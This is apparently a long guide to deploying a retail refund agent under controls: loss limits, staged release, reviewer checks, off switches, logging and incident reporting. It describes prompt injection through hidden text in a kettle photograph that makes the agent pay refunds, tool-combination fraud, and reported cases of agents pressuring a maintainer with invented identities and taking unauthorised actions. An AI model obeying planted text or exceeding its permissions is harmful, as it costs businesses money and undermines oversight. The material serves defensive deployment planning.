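At a tenth of the traffic, the retailer could easily justify going ahead. If staff take ten minutes over each refund and cost £15 an hour, handling 200 cases costs £500 a week. Even at the upper bound, a failure rate of 1%, the agent would lose about £100 a week. At that rate, there is about a 5% chance of five or more failures in a given week, but five would still cost only £250.

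A new attack could raise the failure rate far above 1%, and failures caused by an attack aren't independent. If somebody finds a sentence that makes the agent pay and posts it online, hundreds of people may use it in the same week. The last row of the table better represents that situation.

The retailer can reduce the figures in that row with a daily limit. If the 200 cases are spread evenly over five days and the average legitimate refund is £30, the agent would normally pay about £1,200 a day, so the retailer could set the payment system to stop at £1,500 a day. The retailer can then lose at most £1,500 before someone notices if staff compare the payments with the orders every evening, or £7,500 if they do it only on Fridays.

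This is why a limit on losses can justify a release when a test result can't. The 1% bound is a statistical estimate that holds only for cases like those in the test, but the £1,500 limit holds whatever the model produces and however clever the attacker, as long as the payment system's code works. The retailer doesn't need to know the agent's failure rate precisely if it can afford the largest loss the limit allows in a day.

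### Mistakes that no limit can cover

The same reasoning fails for a leaked address. At 200 cases a week, an agent that gave an address to a stranger in 0.1% of cases would leak one every five weeks. Most of these leaks would cause little trouble, but one might reveal the address of a woman who has moved to escape a violent partner. The retailer can't cap that harm at £50 or undo the leak.

Limiting the agent to one order at a time helps, because a leak would then expose one record instead of the whole customer database. But it doesn't reduce the harm to the person whose record leaks. Withholding the address altogether is safer. An agent that needs to confirm a delivery can use a tool that compares the address the customer typed with the one on file and returns only "match" or "no match". The retailer should limit the number of attempts, or a stranger could find the address by guessing.

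Organisations can make some irreversible actions reversible with a little work. They can keep deleted records for 30 days in a separate store that the agent cannot access. They can hold emails for ten minutes before sending them, and refunds until evening. These delays help only if a person or an automated system checks the action before the time runs out.

Some actions that a business needs can do serious harm and can't be reversed. For example, a retailer might have to send a customer's delivery record to the police. A small test release doesn't make this safe, because even the first mistake could do serious harm. The agent can prepare the record, but a person should decide whether to send it.

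### How good a safeguard is human approval?

Nearly all the official advice includes human approval. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended on 11 August that a person review, approve and monitor an agent's actions, particularly where the agent may deal with outside services or other users. That includes a refund agent, which deals with other people all day.

A careful person can stop an agent. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an agent that tried to insert malicious code into a public software project during a cyber test. The agent invented online identities to put pressure on the project's maintainer, but the maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused it. That maintainer knew the project's code well, so this one success is little evidence of how often a clerk with 400 refunds to approve by the end of the day would catch a bad one.

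Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily *automation bias*. IMDA considers it a bigger concern as agents become more capable, with good reason. If an agent is wrong in 1% of cases, a clerk who approves everything without reading it will be right 99% of the time, and neither the clerk nor the supervisor will see anything in an ordinary day's work to show that the clerk has stopped reading.

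IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule the agent and how long they take to respond. Response times can reveal the most careless reviews, because nobody can examine a photograph of a kettle and an order history in three seconds. The overruling rate is harder to interpret. A clerk who never rejects a refund may have stopped paying attention, or the agent may have made no mistakes that week.

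To tell these apart, the retailer can plant errors. It adds 40 wrong requests to the queue over a month, ensures that none can lead to a real payment, and tells staff that some requests are planted but not which ones. Suppose the reviewers reject 30 of them, or 75%. If the agent makes 20 wrong requests a week at full traffic, about five would get through, at a cost of up to £250. With only 40 planted errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 86%, which means roughly three to eight wrong payments a week. The planted errors also need to resemble the agent's real ones, because reviewers will easily notice an implausible request, such as a £900 refund for a toaster.

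### Making approvals easier to get right

The information reviewers see can matter as much as the effort they make. In the coffee machine case, the agent asked four times to refund £45. A reviewer who saw only "Refund £45 for a coffee machine?" would probably approve every request. If the fourth request also showed "£135 already refunded on this order", the reviewer would have reason to stop. That figure should come from the payment system, because an agent that has made a mistake may leave it out of its summary. The code that determines when approval is required needs the same total.

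According to Rajah & Tann, Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, asks for approval by default before it edits files, runs commands, contacts the network or uses outside tools, and it explains complicated commands in plain English. Users can approve some actions in advance so they have fewer requests to read. Software also checks for suspicious commands and sends them to a person, even if the user has already approved that kind of command. Tencent wants to avoid tiring its users while keeping the approvals that matter. Whether this works depends on how many bad commands users still approve.

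The Five Eyes agencies suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person when the stakes are high. A second agent costs little and doesn't get tired. But if it uses the same model and reads the same receipt, the hidden text that fooled the first agent may fool it too. For the coffee machine refund, ordinary code that adds up the refunds on the order would be a better second check.

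For routine refunds, I think approval is most useful for a short time, while the retailer learns how the agent handles real cases and before it lets the agent pay anyone without approval. Checking 2,000 small refunds a week permanently is slow and tiring, and the money limits are a better safeguard. Reviewers can then concentrate on refusals, large sums and the disclosure of personal data, which are rare enough for people to read properly.

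### How fast can the limits widen?

The retailer can also use the loss it will accept to decide when to give the agent more work. Suppose it is willing to lose £300 a week. After *N* checked cases without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 divided by *N*. If the agent then handles *T* cases a week at up to £50 each, the weekly loss at that bound is:

*T* × (3 ÷ *N*) × £50

This stays within £300 as long as *T* is no more than twice *N*. Two clean weeks at 200 cases a week would give the retailer 400 clean cases, so it could go up to 800 a week. One clean week at that level would bring the total to 1,200, which is enough for the full 2,000 a week. The agent could therefore reach full traffic after three weeks in stage 3.

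Only checked cases count. If staff and software together check just a quarter of the 400, the retailer has 100 clean cases and should stay at 200 a week. A few failures can slow the release without ending it. With two wrong refunds in 400 cases, the upper bound is about 1.6%, and the retailer could raise the traffic only to about 380 a week. For leaked addresses, the retailer should set a stricter rule beforehand that one leak sends the agent back to stage 1, because after weeks of good results people will be tempted to call the leak a fluke.

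A fault that affects one case in 1,000 has about a 30% chance of not appearing in those 1,200 cases, and would then occur about twice a week at full traffic. The retailer can accept this if each failure costs £50.

The retailer needs separate evidence before it raises the £50 limit, because a thousand refunds without a failure for kettles and toasters are little evidence about expensive coffee machines. A higher limit also makes the agent a more attractive target. The retailer should start a new count for the larger refunds. It shouldn't extend the agent's working hours in the same week, because if failures rose, it wouldn't know which change had caused the rise.

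### Stopping the agent

According to Turner, the NCSC wants organisations to be able to halt an agent immediately, and warns that this may require cutting its network access and its connection to the model as well as stopping its program. For the refund agent, the supervisor should first cancel the payment credential and freeze the refunds already queued, since those would otherwise go out even after the agent had stopped.

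The retailer should rehearse this before stage 3, using a half-finished test refund. The supervisor may find that the agent has told a customer her money is on its way when the payment is frozen, and someone then has to write to her.

Stopping the agent also requires people who can take over its work. At ten minutes each, 2,000 refunds take about 333 hours, a week's work for roughly nine full-time staff. If the retailer has moved all nine to other work, its supervisor will hesitate to stop the agent, because thousands of customers would be left waiting. Version 1.5 of Singapore's framework warns that staff can lose their skills as agents take over the work, and that this can threaten business continuity. The retailer could have staff handle one refund in 20, which would keep them in practice and provide human decisions to compare with the agent's.

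### What can a deployer borrow from developers?

Developers have restricted access to some of their systems in 2026. ASD's harness note mentions two such programs. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos model for defensive cyber-security work. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber partnership with Australia provides advanced AI tools to verified defenders. In both cases the developer chose the users and the purpose before offering the system more widely.

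A deployer can also start with known users, as GovTech did with its coding agents. The retailer's employees buy kettles too, so it could let the agent handle their refunds first. Employees are more likely than other customers to report a strange answer. They are also less likely to steal, which lowers the risk but makes their cases poor evidence of how the agent will cope with thieves.

It can also withhold one dangerous function while releasing the rest. A model developer does this by restricting who may use certain abilities. The retailer can do it more simply by leaving out the tool.

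The vetting is harder to copy. Anthropic can choose a few organisations for Glasswing, but a shop has to accept refund requests from anyone who has bought something.

A developer's decision to release a model also doesn't settle whether the retailer should release its agent. The restrictions in ASD's note concern attacks on computer systems, and an agent built on a model that is safe in that respect may still pay for the same toaster three times. And if, as ASD found, a good harness can bring a middling model close to the best ones at finding security flaws, withholding the best model from the public doesn't keep that ability from everyone. The retailer should therefore set its gates by what its own agent can reach and do, even if the underlying model has been on the market for a year.

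## What has to happen after launch?

Suppose the refund agent now handles all 2,000 cases a week. Six months after testing, the retailer is probably running a different configuration, so the test results describe a system it no longer uses. The supplier has installed a newer model, a manager has added two sentences about loyalty points to the instructions, and the agent's memory holds notes on thousands of real customers instead of a few invented ones.

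The retailer may not know about every change. A developer can alter a model without renaming it, and an engineer can give the agent extra access to solve an urgent problem and forget to remove it. TechTarget's *News brief* lists this "privilege creep" among the concerns in the Five Eyes guidance. A test result can also go out of date even if the agent stays the same, because attackers find new methods.

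According to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms*, the FCA found that some financial firms did not adapt their monitoring as their AI systems changed. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) reports that better firms managed their suppliers so that they could anticipate model updates and product changes. The FCA says these examples create no new requirements.

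A contract can oblige the supplier to announce changes, but the supplier can't announce a change it doesn't know about. As an extra check, the retailer can run the same 20 test cases every night, which costs £4 at 20p a run. If a hidden change makes the agent fail in 10% of cases, 20 runs have about an 88% chance of including a failure. The check often misses smaller changes, since a failure rate of 1% would show up on only about 18% of nights.

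### Which changes need a new test?

In a full retest, the retailer runs its ordinary, faulty and hostile cases again and starts counting clean runs from zero. In a partial retest, it runs only the cases that the change could affect. In a new legal assessment, it checks whether the change brings new duties or undermines the way the retailer meets existing ones. The responses below are suggestions, and no regulator has prescribed them.

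| Change | Retest | New legal assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| New kettles at familiar prices | None | No |
| The payment provider rewords its error messages | Partial: timeouts and failed payments | No |
| The retailer extends its returns period | Partial: cases near the old and new deadlines | A short check against consumer law |
| The instructions gain a passage on how freely to use tools | Full | Only if it reduces human approval |
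| New model or harness version | Full | For a high-risk system, yes |
| The agent can read a new data source | Full, with attacks hidden in that source | Yes |
| The agent can take a new action | Full, including combinations with its old actions | Yes |
| Staff stop approving refusals | Full for refusals | Yes |
| Customers send their own AI agents to claim refunds | Partial: persistent, automated claimants | Yes |
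| Six months pass without a known change | Partial: new attacks | No |

Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment with short passages of instructions showed that the length of an edit is a poor guide to how much testing it needs. It is also worth running a few tests after removing a tool, because an agent that can no longer finish a task one way may look for another, as the agent at the Medicare portal did.

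Sometimes a change takes effect before the retailer can test it. If the supplier installs an urgent security fix overnight, the retailer can go back to requiring human approval for the agent's actions the next morning, until the retest is finished.

### The refund agent learns to change addresses

About ten customers a week notice after ordering that they gave the wrong delivery address. The retailer wants the refund agent to correct these addresses before the parcels leave the warehouse, so it gives the agent a tool that accepts an order number and a new address but never reveals the old one.

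| Earlier evidence | Does it still hold? |
|---|---|
| Tests of the £50 limit in the payment system's code | Yes. The code is the same and doesn't depend on the model. |
| 300 ordinary refund cases without a failure | Not automatically, because the model now receives the description of another tool in every case. Running all 300 again costs £60. |
| Failed attacks on refunds | Partly. The same hidden text could now redirect a parcel. |
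| Tests for leaked addresses | Partly. The old address stays hidden, but the new one passes through the conversation, the logs and perhaps the memory. |
| Staff rejected 75% of planted wrong refunds | Not for addresses. Nobody has measured how well staff recognise a fraudulent one. |
| Rehearsal of the off switch | No. The supervisor must now stop parcels as well as payments. |
| The daily limit on refunds | Only for refunds. A redirected television never passes through the payment system. |

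If I were the retailer's finance director, the last row would worry me most, because the money limits were the main reason for letting the agent work alone. A thief who redirects ten £400 orders takes £4,000 of goods without triggering any of those limits. The new tool needs its own limits. If it can change only orders of up to £100, and can make no more than five changes a day, the retailer can lose at most £500 of goods a day this way.

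A customer can also exploit the agent's powers to change addresses and issue refunds by using them together. Suppose a dishonest customer has the agent redirect her £45 toaster to a friend's flat, then complains that it never reached her home. The agent treats the toaster as undelivered and refunds £45, so she has both the toaster and the money. The address change was valid and the refund was under the limit, so testing each tool separately would not reveal the problem. The retailer needs test cases that use both tools, and a rule that sends any refund request on a redirected order to a member of staff.

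Address changes should start at the first release stage while refunds carry on as before. But at ten requests a week, the retailer would need 30 weeks to collect 300 real proposals, and another 30 to pass the next gate. A person who spends five minutes on each request needs less than an hour a week, so the retailer can sensibly keep that person permanently instead of gathering the evidence for letting the agent change addresses alone.

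### Meta's Muse in Britain

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that shops, books travel and sends emails, in the UK on 24 November 2026. More than 10 million people had downloaded it since its American launch in September, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026). Three British regulators had dealt with Meta beforehand.

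In the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), chief executive Paul Arnold says the regulator made clear to Meta that users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. Meta agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, which lets the ICO examine the technology and users' experience of it as Muse develops. The statement does not specify what Meta will report or how often.

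The CMA persuaded Meta to make its terms and conditions fairer. Under the new terms, described in Realtid's Swedish news report *Meta sa nej till test av AI-agent*, Meta must provide the service with reasonable care. The terms also make clear that Muse can give wrong answers or fail to carry out a task as intended. But Sarah Cardell, the CMA's chief executive, says in LBC's *Regulators issue warnings after UK brands sign up to Meta's AI assistant*, "We now need to examine carefully how Muse actually works in practice."

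The FCA wanted to test Muse jointly with Meta in the regulator's test environment before the launch, but Meta declined, according to Colin Payne, the FCA's head of innovation. Realtid reported his account, citing Wired. Payne also said that such tests normally take weeks or months to prepare and that Meta had told the FCA of its plans only the month before, so there may have been too little time. Meta describes its dealings with the regulators as constructive.

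New terms and a reporting scheme do not replace that test. Meta's own staff had found faults in Muse, including a message that contained random bank balances. The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* reports that most of the known faults apparently came from one bug, which Meta has fixed. An outside test might have found other faults or given the regulators better grounds for confidence.

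The American version of Muse can access users' bank balances, investments and mortgages, but the British version can't. Cyprus Mail reports that Meta wants to connect the British version to banking services after speaking to regulators and obtaining any licences it needs. Muse would still be a personal assistant, but with access to a user's overdraft it might start recommending loans, and arranging them can require FCA authorisation.

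A Legal 500 article on Muse identifies three kinds of update that can change a product's legal position even if its purpose stays the same: access to new data, a new action, and less human oversight. For example, an agent that gains access to a user's inbox will read messages from people who have never used the service. Meta says Muse needs its user's approval before it buys anything or sends an email, and removing that step would reduce human oversight. The three categories are the lawyers' analysis, and the regulators' letter to ministers mentions product changes only in general terms. The ICO's Malcolm comes closer to the lawyers' point, warning that changing data access permissions may create security risks.

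The retailer's address tool lets the agent take a new action and use personal data in a new way. Before switching it on, the retailer should check whether it needs to update its data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people whose data it uses.

Meta advertises Muse as a way to chase refunds, so it may affect the retailer even if the retailer's refund agent never changes. A customer's agent can write at any hour and repeat a claim 50 times. Shops will need to work out how to recognise a customer's agent and establish what it has permission to do. The FCA expects this of financial firms, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*.

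### What to record

If a customer complains in March about a refund in January, the retailer should be able to reconstruct the whole trajectory. For that it needs to keep:

- the versions of the model, harness and instructions, and the permissions in force at the time
- the full text that the model received at each step, with any attachments
- every model output, tool call and tool result
- every human approval, including what the reviewer saw
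- the payment system's own record.

The agent may also have read something outside the retailer's systems. SC Media's *Defend AI together, or fail alone* recommends saving a copy of any web page or file the agent encountered, because a page with hidden instructions may change or disappear before anyone investigates. Investigators can't rely on running the case again, because the agent may behave differently the next time. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a workshop held by the US agency NIST raised the same problem.

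A supplier that hosts the agent holds most of this record. The retailer still has the logs of its own systems, as an executive of the security company Mitiga notes in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*. Those logs could prove that £45 left the account four times, but they wouldn't contain the text that led the agent to request the payments.

The same article gives a good reason to keep logs for longer than a month. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the Medicare breach. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police, and nobody noticed for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. In each case, a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had none left from the incident to examine. Keeping them for six months would have been long enough for all three.

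Six months of full logs also create a second copy of customers' names, complaints and photographs of their kitchens. Mondaq's *The DRCF's Quiet Warning To Businesses On Agentic AI* explains that the DRCF's regulators called for auditable records in their March paper, but also want agents to use only the data they need. These aims conflict. A reasonable compromise is to let only a few people see the full text, replace names with codes in the copies that reviewers read, and delete the text after six months. The retailer can keep the amounts, times and version numbers for longer. Someone investigating in month eight would then see that the agent paid a refund, but not the hidden sentence that caused it.

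Storing the logs of an agent like this one costs very little, and far less than reading them. If each case has 60 kilobytes of text and a 2-megabyte photograph, six months of cases fill about 107 gigabytes. At 2p per gigabyte a month, that is about £2 a month.

### What to watch and how much to read

Software can check every case for some failures. It can compare the agent's messages with the payment records and raise an alert when the agent says it made a refund that never happened. It can also flag several payments on one order, refunds just below the limit, blocked tool calls, and any appearance of the fake customer's details.

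Other problems show up only in totals. Suppose the agent normally proposes to refuse 10% of 2,000 claims a week, or about 200. If the cases were independent, random variation would leave the total between about 160 and 240 in nearly every week, so a week with 300 proposed refusals needs an explanation. The cause may be harmless, such as a rush of late returns after Christmas, or the supplier may have changed the model midweek. The retailer can check which by splitting the total by day and by version.

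People still have to read some conversations. The CMA advises reviewing refund exchanges regularly, according to Mondaq's *Agentic AI And Consumer Law*, but gives no number. If the retailer reviews 60 random cases each week, it has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a fault that affects 5% of cases. At five minutes per case, the review takes five hours a week and costs £75.

A random sample often misses rare faults. If two cases in a week go wrong, a sample of 60 has only about a 6% chance of including either. Reviewers should therefore also read complaints, cases that software has flagged, and the first cases after any change. They should keep these results separate from those of the random sample, because flagged cases contain more errors than usual and would make the agent's overall failure rate look too high.

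### When something goes wrong

An alert shows that the agent has refunded 22 customers for cracked kettles based on the same photograph. The photograph contains hidden instructions for the agent to pay.

The supervisor first has to decide how much to suspend. Stopping only refunds would let the agent keep answering questions about deliveries, but the hidden text might affect those answers too, so it is safer to stop everything until someone has investigated. Legal 500 advises companies to specify in the contract who can suspend individual features, what happens to actions already in progress, and the conditions for restoring a feature.

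An automatic stop would act sooner. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that it was probably unrealistic to rely on a human for every agent action. CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* reports that the Bank was considering circuit breakers that would halt trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. On a smaller scale, the retailer can set its payment system to freeze refunds when the same photograph appears in a third claim.

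Next, the supervisor withdraws the agent's credentials. Shutting down one server may not stop the agent, because it can act through several connected services. ExecutiveGov also reports this difficulty from the NIST workshop. The retailer needs a list of every credential the agent holds, including the one for its mailbox. If credentials expire after 30 minutes, the supervisor must also stop the service that issues new ones. An engineer should save the agent's memory and logs before anyone resets it, since a reset could destroy the evidence.

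The refunds still on hold are easy to cancel. The engineer then searches the older logs for the same photograph and finds nine more £45 refunds. The retailer paid these last week, so it has lost £405. Some actions can be reversed only with copies that the agent can't reach. At PocketOS, the coding agent could reach the backups, and the company's founder said it had blanket permission to run deletion commands without a user's confirmation, according to IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?*.

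The retailer should tell the supplier the same day, because other shops may be receiving the same photograph. Customers with honest claims whose refunds are frozen need an explanation. If personal data has leaked, UK law requires the retailer to notify the ICO within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Disclosing a single address can be serious enough for the ICO to act. In October 2026 it reprimanded Staffordshire Police for disclosing a domestic abuse victim's home address to the alleged abuser.

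Finally, the testers should add the photograph to the test set, together with variations in wording and layout. They should first run the attack on the old configuration. If it succeeds in 20 of 50 runs before the repair and in none of 50 afterwards, the repair has clearly helped, although the attack could still work up to about 6% of the time. The testers should also hide some variations from whoever writes the repair, who might otherwise block only the examples they have seen. The repaired agent then needs its own retest.

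### Should organisations report near misses?

Suppose the payment system had refused all 31 refunds because of a limit in its code. The retailer would have lost nothing and might have told nobody. But the hidden text would still have worked on its agent, and another shop using the same product without that limit would be vulnerable.

The main argument for reporting near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't, is that many companies run agents on similar models, so each can learn from a failure elsewhere, as SC Media argues. Near misses also show which safeguards work, which can't be learned from disasters alone. Aviation has reported near misses for decades, and NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots and others since 1976.

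The UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in August 2026 that agents had taken unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and it found no resulting harm. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* uses the case to argue for a common reporting format that records the agent's task, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how people contained the incident and what followed.

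Without a shared format, nobody can count incidents consistently. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database lists 30 incidents since 2022, but OpenAI alone has disclosed 53 cases in which agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms, according to ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*. Definitions also differ. The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October exclude actions caused by prompt injection from their definition of a control incident, as the Mitiga executive complains in TechRadar, so the kettle photograph wouldn't count.

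Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said on 19 October that the financial regulator's rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near misses. She called near-miss reporting for agents "a regulatory priority", according to Legal 500.

This is a change of course. The FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, published final rules on incident reporting in March 2026. Mondaq's *Operational Resilience* notes that these rules do not require firms to report near misses. When they take effect on 18 March 2027, larger firms will have to send a first report within 24 hours of deciding that an incident is reportable, and payment providers within four hours. The FCA will presumably have to amend these rules or add new ones, and it will need to define "significant".

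A loose definition of a near miss would create a lot of paperwork. If the retailer's payment system blocks 20 improper requests a week and each report takes half an hour, staff would spend 520 hours a year writing reports. Most would describe the same few faults, and the regulator would struggle to find the important ones. A better rule would require one report for each new cause, with a count of how often it occurred, and reserve urgent reports for near misses that could have injured someone or affected many people.

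Companies also fear that a report will be used against them. The ICO made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta after reports that agents had bypassed protections and reached outside systems, and California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI. An attack on Hugging Face would have been hard for regulators to ignore, so these cases are weak evidence of how they would treat a company that reported something as minor as a blocked refund. Still, a company's lawyers may well advise it to write down as little as possible.

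President Trump's AI task force has discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could disclose weaknesses and attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Complete immunity would go too far, because a careless company could escape liability by reporting its own failures. A narrower rule could stop regulators from using a near-miss report as evidence for a fine, but leave the company fully liable for any harm its agent causes.

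No such protection or duty applies to the retailer's refund agent today. The retailer can still keep its own list of near misses and send each new kind to its supplier, the only company that can notice that the same photograph has turned up at 40 shops.

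## How far have organisations got, and where should one begin?

A refund agent that pays customers without approval is unusual, at least in British finance. The clearest figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the FCA and published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that replied, 105 completed the full version, which included detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of the 105 had deployed agents. But at most 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for sensitive work such as starting payments, executing trades or approving outcomes for customers.

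Most of these agents only advise. In the survey, 80% of firms had agents that support a person's decision, 46% had agents that act within set rules, and 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy. The refund agent could count as acting within set rules, because of its £50 limit, or as needing approval for certain actions, because staff review its refusals.

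Agents that deal with customers are also less common than agents that help staff with office work or programming. Only 16% of firms used agents to send customers automated messages, or 34% including those that planned to.

### What counts as autonomy?

Other surveys make agents look far more independent. CIO Dive, a trade news site, reports a June survey of financial firms by the Cloud Security Alliance. EY, an accounting and consulting firm, published a broader one in December, EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026). The results depend heavily on the wording:

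| Who asked | Who answered | What the figure covers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England and FCA | 105 UK financial firms | Firms with broadly autonomous agents | 2% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Financial firms with agents | Firms that give their agents autonomy | 93% |
| EY | 1,754 business and government leaders | Organisations that let agents make or approve material decisions | 41% |
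| EY | The same leaders | Organisations that let agents start financial transactions | 21% |

Much of the gap between 2% and 93% could come from different definitions of "autonomy". If the term also covered agents that act within set rules or need approval only for certain actions, between 58% and 88% of the British firms with agents would count as giving them autonomy. The exact share depends on how many firms have more than one kind of agent.

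McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on AI, surveyed 1,719 people on how widely their organisations use agents (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, *The state of AI in 2026*, 2026). At organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion a year, 40% of respondents said they had moved beyond pilots and were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%, but this group includes every organisation below $1 billion, so the figure is weak evidence about a firm of 20 people. The highest share for any single function was 12%, in IT, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

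Tinkoff and colleagues also found that 32% of respondents' organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with coding agents instead. These organisations then have to do more of the testing themselves.

Engineers who build agents describe being quite cautious. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom worked on deployed agents, and interviewed 20 teams. They found that teams achieved reliability more through the design of the whole system than through better algorithms. According to a summary of the study in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68% of production agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate them. Agents built on models released since the study may already run for longer. Evaluation by people gets expensive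 as agents take on more cases.

### Checks before launch and after it

Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 94% of the British financial firms surveyed had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, and 84% had a central forum for governing AI or its risks. But only about half reported ongoing monitoring, tests for leaked data or periodic reviews. These figures cover AI in general. The gap between having policies and checking systems is more worrying for agents, because a supplier's update can make a firm's earlier tests out of date.

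Firms also know much less about the AI they buy than about the AI they build. For their own systems, 77% relied on deep technical understanding, compared with 24% for other companies' systems. Legal 500 reports that 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and on contracts for the most important systems they bought.

Those assurances may be weakest on attacks. In a University of Cambridge survey, 35% of AI vendors made attacks on AI a priority, compared with 50% of financial firms and 57% of regulators, according to Cambridge Network's *Cambridge report finds AI integration gap and risks in financial services*. This may be because vendors know their defences are good, but a customer can't tell without seeing test results for the configuration it is buying.

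### What the answers cannot show

All these figures are self-reported. The Bank and the FCA's survey was also voluntary (Whittaker, 2026), so firms that are proud of their controls or use a lot of AI may have been more willing to answer. The survey counts each firm once, but the ten largest users among the respondents ran 43% of all the AI systems reported. It therefore can't show what share of agents have broad autonomy.

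Organisations may also rate themselves generously. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* found that 53% of firms spent less than $100,000 a year on AI yet reported high maturity in generative and agentic AI. Packaged products might make high maturity possible on a small budget, but a firm can buy a mature product without being able to control it.

EY reports that 99% of organisations had an agent problem or near miss in the past year. That figure includes wrong actions that a control blocked before they did any harm, and EY did not measure severity. EY would therefore count a single refused £51 refund at the retailer in the same group as a company losing its database.

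EY also found that only 6% of organisations could monitor, detect and recover from errors across most or all of their agents. Among organisations that reported a wrong action by an agent, 77% of those with this ability had stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of those without it. EY notes that this is a correlation. The true difference may be larger, because an organisation that doesn't monitor its agents may never learn of the wrong actions that took effect.

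A questionnaire can't establish whether a control works, either. In EY's survey, 65% of respondents said they could halt an agent or revoke its access immediately. The retailer would have said the same before its rehearsal, which might have shown that queued refunds still went out after the agent stopped.

### What holds organisations back?

Many organisations probably don't know about all the AI they already use. IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026) describes a survey of 300 banking leaders in which 92% reported at least one language model that staff had developed or were running outside formal governance. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell software for managing AI, took part in the research. The figure also includes models without tools, and it counts a bank with one such model the same as a bank with 50. Still, an employee can set up an agent with only a subscription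 and permission to connect it to the company's email.

Accountability looks clearer on paper than in practice. Most firms in the survey by the Bank and the FCA reported formal accountability, but The Paypers reports that the FCA still thinks many firms invest too little in governance. Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and 78 of their licensed affiliates in July and August 2026. According to HK01's Chinese-language report *代理型AI席捲金融業！*, 30% used agents, and keeping accountability and human oversight clear was becoming harder as firms added applications. Firms also reported trouble integrating systems and turning pilots into live services, as well as uncertain costs and benefits, limited data and a skills shortage.

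British banks and insurers described the skills shortage in more detail at three meetings in late 2025. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), participants say risk departments are cautious about AI, partly because few people understand it well, and that this caution may delay projects. They disagree about whether it is excessive. For an agent that can move money, a delay may cost less than a hasty launch.

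There is much less evidence that organisations lack places to test. Participants at the meetings generally thought the FCA's two testing schemes were sufficient. But those schemes serve financial firms, and a regulator's test environment doesn't contain a firm's own payment key, instructions or irregular records. A firm still has to build that part of the environment itself or get it from its supplier.

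Commercial pressure, however, pushes organisations to move quickly. McKinsey tells banks that "there is no grace period" for adopting AI, and Boston Consulting Group estimates that AI could bring retail banks more than $370 billion a year in profit by 2030 and beyond, according to The Business Times' *Banks enter a critical era of AI adoption*. Both firms sell advice on AI. There is reason for patience, because only 37% of respondents to McKinsey's own survey reported any effect of AI on their organisation's operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. A retailer that spends an extra month on its refund agent probably loses little more than a month's savings.

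### Do agents need governance of their own?

Regulators disagree about how much agents change. According to Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), the FCA tells firms not to treat AI governance as a separate compliance exercise, because its existing framework provides the foundation. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, argued in November that people have always had to delegate work to others whose aims may differ. He did not call for new regulation.

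Sarah Breeden, also of the Bank of England, is less sure. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reports that she thinks agents could require changes to financial regulation, partly because AI could amplify volatility when markets are under strain. Her argument is about trading, so it has little bearing on refunds. But the FCA also plans to work with other regulators, industry and AI developers on a framework for agents' identity and the authority people delegate to them. This framework is relevant to any shop that customers' agents approach.

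A similar dispute arises inside an organisation. One side would give agents a policy, committee and approval process of their own. The other would rely on the procedures that already exist for security, changes to software and suppliers. The refund agent gives each side some support:

| Problem | Existing procedure | Is it enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The payment key allows too much | Security staff review who has access to what | Yes, if the review includes the agent's accounts |
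| The agent splits a £180 refund | Auditors look for payments that someone has split to avoid a limit | Yes, if they check the agent's payments too |
| The supplier installs a new model | The contract requires notice of changes | Yes, if a new model version counts as a change |
| A manager adds two sentences to the instructions | Engineers review changes to code | Only if the retailer treats the instructions as code |
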